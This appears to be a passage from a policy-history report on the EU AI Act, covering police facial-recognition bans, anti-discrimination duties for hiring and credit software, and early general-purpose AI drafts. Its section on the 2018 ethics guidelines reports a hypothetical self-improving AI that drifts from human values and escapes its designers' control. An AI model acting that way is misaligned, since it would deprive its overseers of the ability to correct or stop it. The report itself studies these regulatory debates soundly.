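Few of these terms were settled when the last trilogue began. According to *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation* (Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann, 2025), which draws on more than 100 internal Council documents, France, Italy, Cyprus, Estonia, Latvia, Bulgaria and Hungary wanted a longer list of offences at the ambassadors' meetings in late November. Greece wanted prisons and border areas left out of any ban. Together, these eight countries have about 35% of the EU's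 population, roughly the share that can block a law, so the presidency had to take them seriously.

The text the Council put forward during the trilogue, which Henning published in *The Member States’ Wish List*, had 19 offences. The presidency had dropped racism and xenophobia from its October list of 16 and added computer crime, environmental crime, trafficking in cultural goods, and the seizure of aircraft and ships. The adopted list also has 16 offences, but unlike the October list, it includes environmental crime and the seizure of aircraft and ships, and omits arson, racism and xenophobia. Negotiators seem to have traded offences one by one to reach a target total.

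Parliament got a shorter list than the Commission had proposed, but the adopted article left out parts of the October package. It lets an independent administrative authority approve a use, although the Council's December text had reserved approval for courts. In urgent cases, police can start without approval but must request it within 24 hours, where the Council had wanted 48. The Act excludes national security, so none of these rules bind authorities acting for that purpose.

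Parliament had demanded court approval for targeted searches of recorded footage in connection with a serious crime. The outcome resembles a compromise in the October note. Police need approval, except when they use the software for the initial identification of a suspect.

How much surveillance the exceptions permit in practice will depend on national law. Maggiore and colleagues quote the lawyer Anton Ekker, who expects the exceptions to have little effect because constitutions and other national laws still protect people. They also quote the legal scholar Rosamunde van Brakel, who answers that oversight mostly begins after a violation. Either view could be right, depending on the country.

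### The bans that Parliament added

Parliament's 2023 position also banned several practices that the Commission had not. In August 2021, nearly two years before Parliament voted, the campaign group EDRi (2021) had already asked for bans on emotion recognition, on AI that claims to predict criminal behaviour, and on sorting people by their physical features.

The ban on scraping facial images from the internet or security cameras survived almost intact. Government officials had signalled in October 2023 that they were open to it. Governments gave up little by accepting it, because privacy regulators were already punishing the practice. In 2022, the Italian and Greek authorities each fined Clearview AI, an American company that had built a database of scraped facial images, €20 million.

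Parliament got less of what it wanted on emotion recognition. It had sought a ban in policing, border management, workplaces and education. Henning notes that many researchers doubt software can read emotions. The presidency offered either a limited ban in all four areas or a ban in workplaces and education only. The second option became law, so police may use the software on suspects.

The Act bans predictive policing only in part. Parliament had wanted to ban any AI system that assesses how likely a person or group is to offend. In October 2023, the ambassador of Spain, which then held the Council presidency, called such systems an important tool for police. Spain and the Netherlands were the only EU countries that admitted to using them. In the Council's December text, the ban applied only if police opened an investigation against someone solely because of a prediction, without reasonable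 suspicion or a meaningful human check. The adopted ban is wider because it covers the risk assessment itself, but only if the software relies solely on profiling or personality traits. Police can still use a system that supports a human assessment based on objective facts linked to a crime, and the ban doesn't cover predictions about places.

The outcome is most confusing for software that infers traits such as race, religion or political opinion from biometric data. The Council wanted an exception for traits directly linked to a specific crime. In a paper of 24 November 2023, France said police must be able to search for a violent extremist by, for example, a badge that shows a political opinion. Henning concluded from the first reports that Parliament had prevailed, but Maggiore and colleagues read the final text as leaving police free to use such systems. The adopted article bans the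 practice but excludes the labelling and filtering of lawfully acquired biometric data and the "categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement". That last phrase is vague enough to support Maggiore and colleagues' reading.

### Police interests or timing?

A sceptic could say that timing had little to do with any of this, and that governments simply protected their police. *The AI Act Roller Coaster* (Palmiotto, 2025, *European Journal of Risk Regulation*) gives this objection a good deal of support. It traces the Act through the legislative process to find out what raised or lowered the protection of fundamental rights. For example, governments loosened the rules on live identification in 2022, Parliament tightened them in 2023, and negotiators agreed on a version in between.

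In a working version from June 2024, Palmiotto concluded that the trilogues were the decisive stage for rights and that Parliament had strengthened safeguards overall. But the Council had the most influence on law enforcement, migration and national security. Palmiotto attributes this to member states' reluctance to give the EU authority over these areas.

Timing does not seem to have decided which bans survived. The bans that Parliament added all entered the negotiating text at the same time, but they fared differently. Scraping mattered least to governments, and the ban on it survived, while the ban on emotion recognition survived only outside policing and border control. The moratorium proposed in 2020 had very early support but still disappeared within weeks, although there is no direct evidence that German or French objections were the cause.

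But police interests do not explain why live identification got narrower exceptions than the Commission had proposed. Police forces wanted this technology more than most of the others, and at least eight governments were pressing for more freedom to use it. If they had got their way, the list of 32 offences would have grown, but it was cut by half.

The most likely reason is that the negotiations started from different points. Because the 2021 proposal already contained a ban, a failure to agree on its exceptions threatened the whole law, and governments needed Parliament's consent to widen them. For emotion recognition by police, the proposal had only transparency and high-risk rules. Parliament had to negotiate for a ban, and could give it up without making the text weaker than the original proposal. This explanation is inferred from two cases, and predictive policing partly contradicts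 it, because Parliament added that ban late and it still binds the police, though only narrowly.

Conditions in the final talks probably weakened Parliament's bargaining position too. An official told Maggiore and colleagues that negotiators reached the prohibitions at six in the morning, after talking all night. *EU reaches agreement on the Artificial Intelligence Act*, by the civil society group ECNL, describes the presidency pressing Parliament's exhausted team for concessions on policing and national security that nobody had discussed in preparatory meetings. Henning, citing Euractiv, writes that Tudorache supported the Council's demands at least for a time, while Benifei opposed them.

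Early campaigning got a ban on live identification into the bill, and later argument was about exceptions, where police interests weighed heavily. The ban still mattered a great deal, partly because the Act's bans have applied since 2 February 2025. Negotiators left police emotion recognition and searches of recorded footage in the high-risk category, and the requirements for those uses do not apply until December 2027.

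## Discrimination in hiring, credit and public services: written in first, applied late

Before 2021, biased automated decisions about people were among the AI harms EU officials discussed most, and much of the AI Act's high-risk category exists to prevent them. Since the first draft, the list of high-risk uses has included software that ranks job applicants or scores borrowers, but the duties for listed uses do not yet apply.

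### How bias became the standard example

A model trained on past decisions can also learn the prejudices in them. In 2018, Reuters reported that Amazon had abandoned an experimental recruiting tool because it marked down CVs containing the word "women's". The tool had learned this from ten years of applications, most of them from men. The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, in part by using a risk-scoring system that counted foreign nationality as a risk factor. The Dutch government resigned over the affair in January 2021, three months before the Commission proposed the AI Act.

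By then, bias had been an official concern for nearly two years. The Commission's expert group published its ethics guidelines in April 2019, and one of their seven requirements for trustworthy AI was diversity, non-discrimination and fairness. *Uncovering AI Governance Themes in EU Policies using BERTopic and Thematic Analysis* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2025) found that bias, fairness and vulnerable groups were among the main themes of those guidelines. The researchers used software to sort the sentences of eight EU documents into topics, then labelled the topics by hand. The sample is small, and about 14% of the topics made too little sense to label.

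In its *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the European Commission conceded that people are biased too, but argued that the same bias in an AI system could affect many more victims. EPIC's *EU Commission Seeks Public Comment on AI Plan* (2020) quotes its warning that biased recruitment systems could lead to "unjust and discriminatory outcomes". Under the Commission's proposed test, described in Inside Privacy's *European Commission’s White Paper on Artificial Intelligence*, an AI system would be high-risk only if it operated in a risky sector, such as healthcare or transport, and its use was likely to cause significant harm. The Commission made an exception for hiring and employment, where it wanted to treat AI as high-risk in every sector. In its 2021 proposal, it made this exception the general method, replacing the list of sectors with a list of uses in eight areas, including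 hiring, credit scoring and decisions about public benefits.

Campaigners encouraged this during the consultation on the White Paper. EDRi (2020) argued that AI would probably worsen discrimination because it works on a large scale, its workings are hard to see, and people seldom challenge a computer's decision. It said there were many examples in recruitment. In September 2020, Lacroix (2020), in *Preventing discrimination caused by the use of artificial intelligence*, told the parliamentary assembly of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, that public and private uses of AI had already discriminated against people.

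*What Survives Legalisation?* (Lake, 2026), a master's thesis, compared responses to the 2020 consultation with the adopted Act. It found that proposals about oversight, regulatory design and administrative responsibility left clearer traces than broad ethical or strategic claims did. The comparison cannot show that any response caused any article, since officials may have had the same ideas already. But what happened to the expert group's seven requirements fits the pattern. Human oversight, data governance, transparency and robustness became legal duties for high-risk systems, and non-discrimination became a duty to check data for bias. Societal and environmental well-being, which is much harder to test in a single product, ended up mostly in voluntary codes.

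### Why the Commission wrote product rules

The Commission extended the EU's system of product checks to AI rather than proposing an anti-discrimination law for algorithms, built around the rights of the people affected. In *European artificial intelligence “trusted throughout the world”* (2024), Regine Paul, a political scientist at the University of Bergen, tried to explain this choice by analysing the Commission's policy documents and interviewing policy experts. The interviewees came from the Commission and its expert group, according to the university's *New article by Regine Paul explains drivers of EU’s landmark AI Act*.

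Scholars usually explain risk-based regulation as a way for regulators either to concentrate on the worst problems or to look legitimate. Paul concluded that neither motive fully accounts for the Commission's choice of this approach. Paul argued that "risk" gave officials a way to divide up a field that nobody yet knew how to regulate. They could ban a few uses that conflicted with European values, control others tightly and leave the rest alone. This let them promote European AI as a trustworthy brand and build a common market that could compete with the United States and China. Paul also noted that the control of high-risk systems was tight "at least discursively", a reservation that looks well judged now that lawmakers have postponed the duties for those systems.

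Gabriele Mazzini, who led the drafting at the Commission, gave a plainer explanation in an interview with IESE Insight, a business school's magazine. He said the Commission wanted AI products to circulate freely in the EU, and that people would trust them only if they met minimum standards and did not, for example, discriminate illegally. His explanation is compatible with Paul's.

Addressing discrimination through market rules also had a legal advantage. The EU treaties let the Council and Parliament harmonise market rules by majority, while a new anti-discrimination law needs the agreement of every government. A directive on equal treatment outside the workplace that the Commission proposed in 2008 was still stuck in the Council when officials drafted the AI Act.

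Discrimination in hiring suited product rules unusually well. Officials can list screening job applications as a use, and an identifiable company sells the software, whereas general-purpose models have no single intended purpose to list. EU law had also banned discrimination at work for decades, so the AI Act did not need to define it. Victims mostly lacked evidence. The European Commission's web page *AI Act* explains, using hiring and public benefits as examples, that it is hard to tell whether a system treated someone unfairly if nobody can find out why it reached a decision. Test records and logs can help with that.

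But product rules impose duties on companies and give few rights to the people the software rejects. Almada and Petit, in *The EU AI Act*, call the law a "medley" of product safety and fundamental rights, and warn that it may provide too little of both. *The European Union's AI Act*, a book chapter, criticises the law for leaving critical tasks to AI providers without adequate oversight or redress. The 2021 proposal gave applicants no right to complain or to receive an explanation, but Parliament added both.

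### What the seller of a CV-screening tool must do

Annex III covers AI for recruitment, including software that filters applications or evaluates candidates, so it covers a tool that reads CVs and ranks applicants. The company that sells the tool is the provider and must do most of the compliance work before its first sale.

The provider of a hiring tool has to work out whom the tool could harm and keep reviewing those risks for as long as it is in use. The provider must also check the training and test data for bias that could lead to illegal discrimination, and take measures against it. If a tool tested on 1,000 male and 1,000 female applicants shortlists 300 of the men and 200 of the women, the women's success rate is two-thirds of the men's. That is below the four-fifths that US federal guidelines from 1978 set as a rough warning line. The AI Act sets no such figure. The provider has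 to judge whether the gap reflects the applicants' qualifications or a fault in the tool, which is one reason companies want technical standards.

Testing for ethnic bias is also difficult because the provider needs to know the applicants' ethnicity, which EU privacy law normally forbids companies to process. The AI Act makes an exception if other data, including synthetic data, would not work. The provider must protect the information, share it with nobody and delete it after correcting the bias.

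The provider then writes technical documentation and instructions, which must cover the tool's known limits. It must design the tool to keep logs and to let a recruiter overrule it. Finally, it checks its own compliance, signs a declaration, attaches the EU's CE mark and registers the tool in a public database. Of the systems listed in Annex III, only biometric ones may need a check by an outside body.

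The employer that buys the tool must assign a competent person to oversee it, keep the logs for at least six months and tell applicants that it is using the tool.

### Changes to the list

In the Council, governments mostly made marginal changes to the list. The Slovenian redraft, the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text* (2021), drew on written comments from 18 governments. It added insurance, digital infrastructure and emissions control, and deleted crime analytics, meaning police software that searches large sets of data for patterns. The adopted list covers digital infrastructure and, more narrowly, life and health insurance, but not emissions control or crime analytics. In 2023, Parliament added systems for influencing voters, which also stayed. Hiring, credit scoring and public benefits remained on the list throughout.

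Lawmakers made a larger concession in the classification rules. Both the Council and Parliament wanted some way for harmless systems to escape the high-risk category, and in late 2023 they agreed on a filter, the exemption for listed systems that pose no significant risk. It covers a system that

- performs a narrow procedural task,
- improves the result of work that a person has already finished,
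- detects patterns in earlier decisions without replacing human judgement, or
- does preparatory work for an assessment.

Software that converts CVs into a common format would probably qualify for the exemption. The ranking tool would not, because it automatically evaluates personal characteristics, which is profiling, and the exemption does not cover profiling.

Providers apply the filter themselves, so a company has an incentive to describe its product as preparatory. It must document its reasoning, show it to the authorities on request, and register the system in the EU database. The Commission's 2025 proposal to amend the Act, the Digital Omnibus, would have abolished this registration. WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's blog, reported that the negotiators kept it but reduced the information providers must enter.

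Parliament also added a rule that some organisations must carry out a fundamental-rights impact assessment before first using these systems. The assessment describes in writing whom the system will affect, what harm it could do and how staff will oversee it. Parliament wanted this from nearly all users of high-risk systems, but the final Article 27 covers only public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and users of credit-scoring or life and health insurance systems. Hamburg's city hall would therefore need an assessment for its recruitment software, but an ordinary private employer would not. In 2026 the European Union let organisations reuse parts of the assessment that privacy law already requires.

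### The postponement

On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying the duties for listed uses, which were due to start nine months later. Euronews (2025) gave examples of the software affected, such as tools that analyse CVs, evaluate school exams or assess loan applications. Parliament and the Council reached a deal on 7 May 2026, and the amending law took effect on 27 July, six days before the original start date.

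| Rules | First in the text | Original start | Start now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on live police identification | April 2021 | February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for GPAI models | June 2023, in Parliament's position | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for high-risk uses in Annex III | April 2021 | August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for AI in regulated products | April 2021 | August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

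A system already on the market when the duties begin is covered only if its design later changes significantly. If the CV company sells its first copy in November 2027, it can go on selling the same version to private employers for years without meeting the requirements. Companies therefore have a reason to release products shortly before the rules begin. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by August 2030.

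Lawmakers wrote in the recitals that they delayed the rules mainly because the technical standards and the national authorities that would supervise companies were late, so starting on time would have raised companies' costs too much.

Official EU standards for the Act have been delayed. A company that follows them is legally presumed to comply with it. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission requested them from the European standards bodies in May 2023. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published the first standard, on quality management, only in October 2026. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Simplifying European AI Regulation*, which draws on 15 interviews and a workshop with companies, associations and civil society groups, also found significant hurdles to putting the Act into practice.

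But missing standards did not delay the rules on general-purpose models. European Parliament Research notes that the Commission had not even requested standards for them by October 2026. Model providers can use a code of practice instead, although it does not bring the same legal presumption as standards. The comparison is imperfect, since the general-purpose rules affect a few large companies under one EU office, while the high-risk rules affect many firms under 27 sets of national authorities. Still, the Commission could have tried a temporary code for recruitment software. WSGR Data Advisor also mentions pressure from industry requests for more time and from concern about the global AI race.

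Critics attacked the postponement from opposite sides. In November 2025, more than a hundred civil society groups and trade unions condemned the wider package of digital amendments as a historic rollback of rights. They doubted the official assurance that protection would not fall, since the main protections would start 16 months late. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendments were "more cosmetic than real". On this view, the EU delayed the burden on companies without reducing it.

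In the meantime, equality law still protects job applicants and borrowers. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice also ruled that a credit score can count as an automated decision under the GDPR if a lender relies heavily on it. But these laws mostly help people who already suspect that something went wrong. The AI Act would make providers look for bias before they sell a product, but that obligation does not yet apply. Providers are already allowed to process sensitive data to find bias, under an exception that the 2026 law widened.

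### What early framing won

People who raised discrimination early got it into the Act, but the resulting rules do not yet apply. Getting it into the text still mattered, because hiring and credit scoring stayed in every draft and the 2026 amendments left their Annex III entries unchanged. A concern that lawmakers had accepted so early was very hard to remove.

The same early framing made the rules slow to start. Because the Commission treated discrimination as a matter of product safety, protection depended on standards, compliance checks and national authorities, any of which could be late. When they were late, companies had a credible argument for reopening the timetable. The ban on live police identification needed far less preparation and began on time, as did the much newer duties for GPAI models. The starting date therefore seems to have depended more on the kind of rule than on how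 old the concern was. The Digital Omnibus also added a ban on sexual deepfake apps, which lawmakers set to start on 2 December 2026, a year before the duties for hiring software.

Another postponement is possible. The Commission had proposed that the duties start some months after it confirmed that standards and guidance were ready. In comments that the Council of the European Union collected in February 2026, Ireland preferred fixed dates, and the final law has them. Fixed dates are easier for companies to plan around, but they don't make the standards arrive sooner. As of October 2026, most of the standards were still in development, 14 months before the duties were due to start.

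## Long-term risk: dropped from the 2019 ethics guidelines

The expert group whose guidelines shaped the rules on discrimination also debated the risk that people might one day lose control of AI systems more capable than themselves. The group's first draft had a section on long-term risks, but little of it remained less than four months later.

### A warning that Parliament shortened

Members of the European Parliament had discussed the danger before the expert group existed. According to the Parliament's study *European civil law rules in robotics*, a working group of the legal affairs committee delivered a draft report on 31 May 2016. In it, the committee warned that AI could surpass human intellectual capacity "within the space of a few decades" and that, if nobody prepared, people might lose control of their creation and perhaps the ability "to ensure the survival of the species".

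Parltrack (2016), a website that tracks EU lawmaking, lists a softer version from October 2016, in which the danger would arise only "at some future point" and only if people did not monitor AI closely. In the final resolution, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), the recital no longer mentions a danger, only a possibility that "in the long-term, AI could surpass human intellectual capacity". The European Parliament adopted the resolution by 451 votes to 138, with 20 abstentions.

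The resolution still touched on the concern in two general requests. Parliament thought it essential that humans have control over intelligent machines at all times, and it asked the Commission and governments to stimulate research into long-term risks. Neither came with a specific rule for companies. Most of the legal proposals dealt with liability for damage by robots, and Parliament wanted the definition of a "smart robot" to require at least a minor physical body. A program that ran only in a data centre would not have met that definition, even if it outperformed people.

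### The draft of December 2018

The Commission set up its High-Level Expert Group on AI (AI HLEG) in June 2018, with 52 members, and gave them six months to draft ethics guidelines. AI HLEG's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) appeared on 18 December and listed five "critical concerns". The first four were identifying people without their consent, AI that passes for human, public authorities scoring citizens, and lethal autonomous weapons. The fifth was "potential longer-term concerns".

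Under that heading, the group listed three things that did not exist. They were artificial consciousness, artificial moral agents (machines that reach moral judgements on their own and act on them), and artificial general intelligence (AGI) that improves itself without supervision. AGI is an AI able to learn any intellectual task that a human can.

A footnote on self-improving AGI contains the argument about loss of control. Such a system could build a more powerful successor, which could build another. Even if its designers carefully put human values into the first version, those values might not carry over, because the designers do not build the later versions. The group wrote that the system "might lose alignment with human values" in this way. If, for illustration, each new version had a 99% chance of keeping its predecessor's goals, the chance that the original goals had survived after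 100 new versions would be about 37%.

The group called these concerns "by their very nature speculative" and wrote that their probability might be very low, although the harm could be very high. It also recommended spending resources on reducing uncertainty about long-term risks and "black swans", which it defined in a footnote as events so rare that science cannot calculate their probability. These statements fit together poorly, since it is hard to call a probability low if nobody can calculate it. According to a note above the section, the text had been "highly controversial" and members had not agreed on it.

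Members of the AI HLEG accepted controls on the AI of their own time much more readily. In the chapter on requirements, they asked for more testing and stricter governance as a system's autonomy increases. They also wanted AI systems to have a fail-safe shutdown mechanism.

### What was left in April 2019

The group took comments until 1 February 2019 and published its final text on 8 April. It received more than 500 comments, according to the European Commission's web page for the final text, *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). In *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, Smuha (2019), the group's coordinator, gives AGI and artificial moral agents as the clearest example of commenters contradicting each other. The group's members were just as divided, and they debated the topic until the last hour of their last meeting, in March.

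*No red lines*, an article by Klöver and Fanta that the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch published in English, reported that the section on long-term risks had "disappeared completely" except for a footnote. This overstates the change a little, because the final guidelines still have a short paragraph in which the expert group accepts that people can hypothesise about longer-term concerns and asks for regular assessments. But the guidelines no longer explain how a self-improving system could escape its designers' intentions. They mention AGI only in the footnote, which records that some members thought it could be a long-term risk and many others found this unrealistic.

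The group also moved all the critical concerns from the first chapter to a closing section of examples. The table shows what happened to them in the Commission's proposal of April 2021.

| Concern in the 2018 draft | Final guidelines, April 2019 | Commission proposal, April 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Identification without consent | Kept | Partial ban on live identification by police; other remote identification high-risk |
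| AI that passes for human | Kept | Duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI |
| Citizen scoring | Kept | Ban on some scoring by public authorities |
| Autonomous weapons | Kept | None; the proposal excluded military systems |
| Self-improving AGI and other longer-term concerns | Short paragraph and a footnote | None |

### Industry and the red lines

Most accounts of the guidelines describe a single defeat, in which companies removed whatever might have restrained them. The best-known source is Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz and a member of the group. He told Klöver and Fanta that he and Urs Bergmann, who develops algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, had the job of defining "red lines", things that nobody in Europe should do with AI. After several workshops, they drew up a list that included autonomous weapons, citizen scoring, automated facial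 recognition and covert AI systems. Industry members then pressed the group to delete the term "red lines".

By Klöver and Fanta's count, 26 of the 52 experts came from industry, 23 of them from companies such as Nokia, Google, Airbus and IBM, and three from lobby associations. Four members were experts in ethics. Ursula Pachl of BEUC, a European consumer organisation, particularly blamed Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of the lobby association Digitaleurope, for the removal of the red lines. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment.

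The published draft does not fully match this account. In December 2018, the list was already headed "Critical concerns raised by AI", and the group had added that it might shorten or change the list. The red lines had therefore lost much of their force before the consultation began. In slides on the European Parliament's website, Metzinger pointed out that what remained of them was a statement that there can be situations with no ethically acceptable trade-off. Smuha quotes the guidelines' conclusion that, in such situations, nobody should go ahead with the AI system in that form. This is a real limit, but each developer decides when it applies.

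Metzinger called the whole exercise "ethics washing", meaning that companies cultivate a debate about ethics in order to delay or prevent laws. His charge has some support, because Klöver and Fanta report that the group interrupted its discussion of legislation in November 2018 to finish the guidelines. But as Smuha notes, the same 52 people recommended in June 2019 that the EU explore binding rules on the critical concerns. The Commission proposed a law within two years, with rules on three of the five concerns.

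### Who opposed the section on long-term risks

Academics also opposed the section on long-term risks, and companies may not have been its main opponents. Klöver and Fanta name the AI ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who reportedly threatened to leave the group if the concerns stayed in the text. Their article draws on interviews with group members but quotes neither Dignum nor Floridi. Floridi had, however, made his view public in a 2016 essay for the magazine *Aeon*, where he argued that truly intelligent machines were utterly implausible and that worrying about them distracted people from real problems.

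Smuha's account supports the idea that this was an argument among experts. She writes that on the most disputed points, including AGI, members often did not divide according to the interests they represented. Nearly everyone accepted that long-term risks were worth assessing, but they disagreed about whether AGI was one.

Metzinger conceded to Klöver and Fanta that the scenarios were very unlikely, but he thought the group should not ignore them. In an opinion piece excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, he called the guidelines "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague" and accused them of ignoring long-term risks. He also considered them the best in the world on the subject.

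Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about the risks of advanced technology, shared his disappointment. In *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, a blog post from the day after publication, Häggström (2019) recalls preparing some text with Metzinger towards the end of the group's work. None of it ended up in the final version. He does not describe the text, so we can only guess that it dealt with long-term risk, but he quotes Metzinger's complaint that the guidelines' substance on that subject "has been destroyed".

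Even some specialists in catastrophic risk focused on nearer dangers. Avin and Belfield replied to the consultation for a Cambridge University centre that studies threats to humanity's existence. Their reply, *CSER advice to EU High-Level Expert Group on AI*, criticised the "robot apocalypse" as a story with obvious shortcomings and concentrated on how criminals, terrorists and hostile states could misuse AI over the next five years. Its proposals included having developers let security experts attack their systems to find weaknesses, and monitoring resources such as specialised hardware.

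### Why the concern failed

Long-term risk may have been left out because no event had made the danger visible, because nobody had wording that a regulator could apply, or because opponents inside the group blocked it. The documents support the last two explanations, but for different stages.

Opposition best explains the change to the guidelines. The members' own note in the draft, Smuha's account, and Klöver and Fanta's interviews all support this. The opposition was stronger because the group worked by consensus, voting only as a last resort, and had nine months for a job that members thought needed longer. The guidelines would have lost much of their authority if two well-known ethicists had walked out, while cutting a few paragraphs about the distant future did much less damage. Supporters of the section could have made a threat of their own or written the dissenting opinion that the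 rules allowed, but every member signed, including Metzinger.

Opposition in the group does much less to explain why the 2021 proposal has no rule on long-term risk. The Commission wrote its 2020 White Paper without direct input from the group, as Metzinger and his fellow member Mark Coeckelbergh complained in *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, published in Tagesspiegel Background. The White Paper left out autonomous weapons even though the guidelines had kept them, so being in the guidelines did not guarantee a topic a place in later documents. The Commission did adopt the group's seven requirements, which it describes as guiding its next legislative steps. AGI was not among those seven, or among the ten requirements in the draft guidelines, so keeping the long-term section would probably have made little difference to the bill.

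The lack of usable wording better explains why the 2021 proposal left this risk out. In December 2018, supporters of the concern had a description of a danger and a request for research, but no test for recognising a dangerous system and no list of what its developer must do. By contrast, an official can draft a ban on citizen scoring in a sentence or two. Self-improving AGI would not have fitted the White Paper's test for high-risk AI, because it belonged to no sector and, by the group's own account, nobody could calculate how likely the harm was. It fitted no better into the 2021 proposal, which sorted systems by intended purpose. Such a system might also be dangerous in the laboratory, before anyone sold it, whereas product rules mostly apply when a product is sold.

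Better wording existed for misuse. Avin and Belfield proposed testing by hired attackers, which resembles a duty that lawmakers later wrote for the most capable models. In 2019, however, nobody in the group seems to have proposed such measures against loss of control. This fits Kingdon's picture of a policy stream that is not ready.

It is harder to judge whether the lack of a focusing event explains why long-term risk was dropped. Nothing between 2016 and 2021 would count as a focusing event for loss of control under Birkland's definition, and members who found the danger unrealistic might have changed their minds if they had seen a system misbehave. But the Commission proposed a ban on general citizen scoring without a European scandal over it. China's plans had given people a concrete example of scoring, while there was no such example of self-improving AGI. None of the documents shows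 a member asking for an event or citing its absence as a reason, so this explanation remains plausible but untested.

By 2020, even Metzinger, the concern's best-known supporter in the group, was arguing about other issues. In their article on the White Paper, he and Coeckelbergh criticised it for dividing sectors into high-risk and low-risk and for leaving out autonomous weapons, but they did not mention AGI.

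The proposal of 21 April 2021 had no provision on AI that escapes human control through its own capability. The closest provision was the duty of human oversight, which required that a person be able to interrupt a high-risk system, for example with a stop button. That duty depended on the system's use, so a company training a far more capable model with no particular use in mind would not have had to check whether anyone could control it. Respondents to the Commission's 2021 consultation raised the wider gap in its coverage of general-purpose AI, but loss of control did not return to the negotiations until 2023.

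## General-purpose AI: from exemption to regulated product, 2021 to mid-2023

OpenAI released GPT-3, a large language model, ten months before the Commission proposed the AI Act. GPT-3 could answer questions, translate and write advertisements, though OpenAI had not built it for any one of these tasks. The proposal had no category for such a model. Over the next two years, lawmakers first exempted general-purpose AI, then regulated it according to what customers might use it for, and finally wrote duties for the models themselves. They took the first two steps before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

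### A model without a purpose

The proposal classified an AI system by checking its intended purpose against the high-risk list. The Future of Life Institute's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022) illustrates the limits of this method with software that detects signs of skin cancer and software that detects potholes. Each has one intended purpose, and if a system does both, an official can still check both purposes. GPT-3's customers could keep finding new uses for it, so it had no fixed set of purposes to check and stayed off the list, even if a customer used it to rank job applicants.

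The proposal's rule for passing on responsibility did not solve this. A company became the provider if it changed the intended purpose of a system that was already high-risk, but GPT-3 was not high-risk. A company also became the provider if it sold a high-risk product under its own name, and it would then have to check training data it had never seen. ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that works on responsible AI, warned that small companies might find this impossible and lose access to the best models.

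*General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act* (Boine and Rolnick, 2023) traces the Commission's choice to the scandals of the late 2010s. One involved COMPAS, software that American courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend, and another involved Cambridge Analytica, a company that used Facebook data to target voters. Both used fairly simple statistics for one task. Policymakers came to think of AI as that kind of tool, and of harm as the result of skewed data or a sensitive setting.

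The Commission's White Paper of February 2020 took this view, and GPT-3 came out four months later. Boine and Rolnick attribute the Commission's decision to keep the same approach in 2021 to path dependence, meaning that earlier choices limited later ones. Their explanation fits the history of the high-risk list, which officials built around cases such as biased recruitment.

Their account of what happened next is less convincing. They write that policymakers realised after ChatGPT's release that the law had a significant gap, and decided late to fill it. But the Council's drafts show that governments were already writing clauses about general-purpose AI a year before the release.

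### The warnings of August 2021

Two groups raised the problem within a week of each other, in response to the Commission's consultation on its proposal. The *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act*, dated 4 August 2021, came from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology. A summary of the paper, *Literature note on Future of Life*, lists three main requests: to take account of the full and future risks of AI, to strengthen the protection of fundamental rights, and to boost European innovation. To illustrate the first, FLI cited GPT-3, which often linked Muslims with violence in its output. A bias like that could reach every product built on the model, whatever its purpose.

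Six days later, researchers at Cambridge and the Polytechnic University of Valencia published theirs, *Submission of Feedback to the European Commission's Proposal for a Regulation* (Clarke, Whittlestone and colleagues, 2021). They named GPT-3 and MuZero, a DeepMind system that had learned several games without being given the rules. They expected other companies to adapt such systems for courts or hospitals, and pointed out that the proposal did not make clear which company would then have to meet the requirements. They urged the Commission to work out how to regulate high-risk uses of these systems "now, before these systems become more dominant in the market".

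In the same submission, they worried about digital assistants that give people financial, legal or medical advice, which none of the eight high-risk areas seemed to cover. Fifteen months later, millions of people were asking ChatGPT for such advice. They also wanted the Commission to be able to add new information to the EU's public database of high-risk systems, such as how much computing power a developer had used in training. Computing power later became the Act's first test for systemic risk.

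The Cambridge group supplied ready-to-use wording for other parts of the bill, but on general-purpose systems it asked the Commission only to "consider how" to regulate them. The concern was therefore well described in August 2021 but lacked usable wording.

### Slovenia's exemption

On 29 November 2021, the Slovenian presidency of the Council proposed the first official wording on general-purpose AI, a new Article 52a. Under it, offering or using a general-purpose AI system would not "by themselves only" bring anyone under the law. A company would become the provider if it sold such a system under its own name for a regulated purpose, or built one into a regulated product. These rules would apply whether or not the system was open-source.

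In the chain from OpenAI to SAP to Hamburg's city hall, this left SAP with all the provider's duties and OpenAI with none. The Council of the European Union added a recital asking the makers of general-purpose systems to cooperate with their customers "as appropriate", but recitals do not create obligations. The presidency wrote in its summary of the changes that offering a general-purpose system should not trigger any of the Act's requirements. Open Future, a think tank that works on open access to technology, interpreted the proposal the same way in its note *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021).

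Risto Uuk, who leads FLI's European policy work, has since described the episode more kindly than he did at the time. In his 2026 article for Tech Policy Press, he writes that Slovenia suggested that general-purpose AI might need its own treatment, and calls this "the earliest hint that the use-case structure had a gap". In *The EU AI law will not be future-proof*, Shrishak and Uuk (2022) complained that the compromise text "still fails to address the harms arising from these systems".

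The Slovenian presidency proposed to exempt general-purpose AI, so it is misleading to present its proposal as the first step towards regulation. But the proposal also created a legal category for these systems, which gave anyone who wanted to regulate them an article to amend. The definition listed functions such as speech recognition, video generation, question answering and translation, and the next two presidencies kept nearly the same list.

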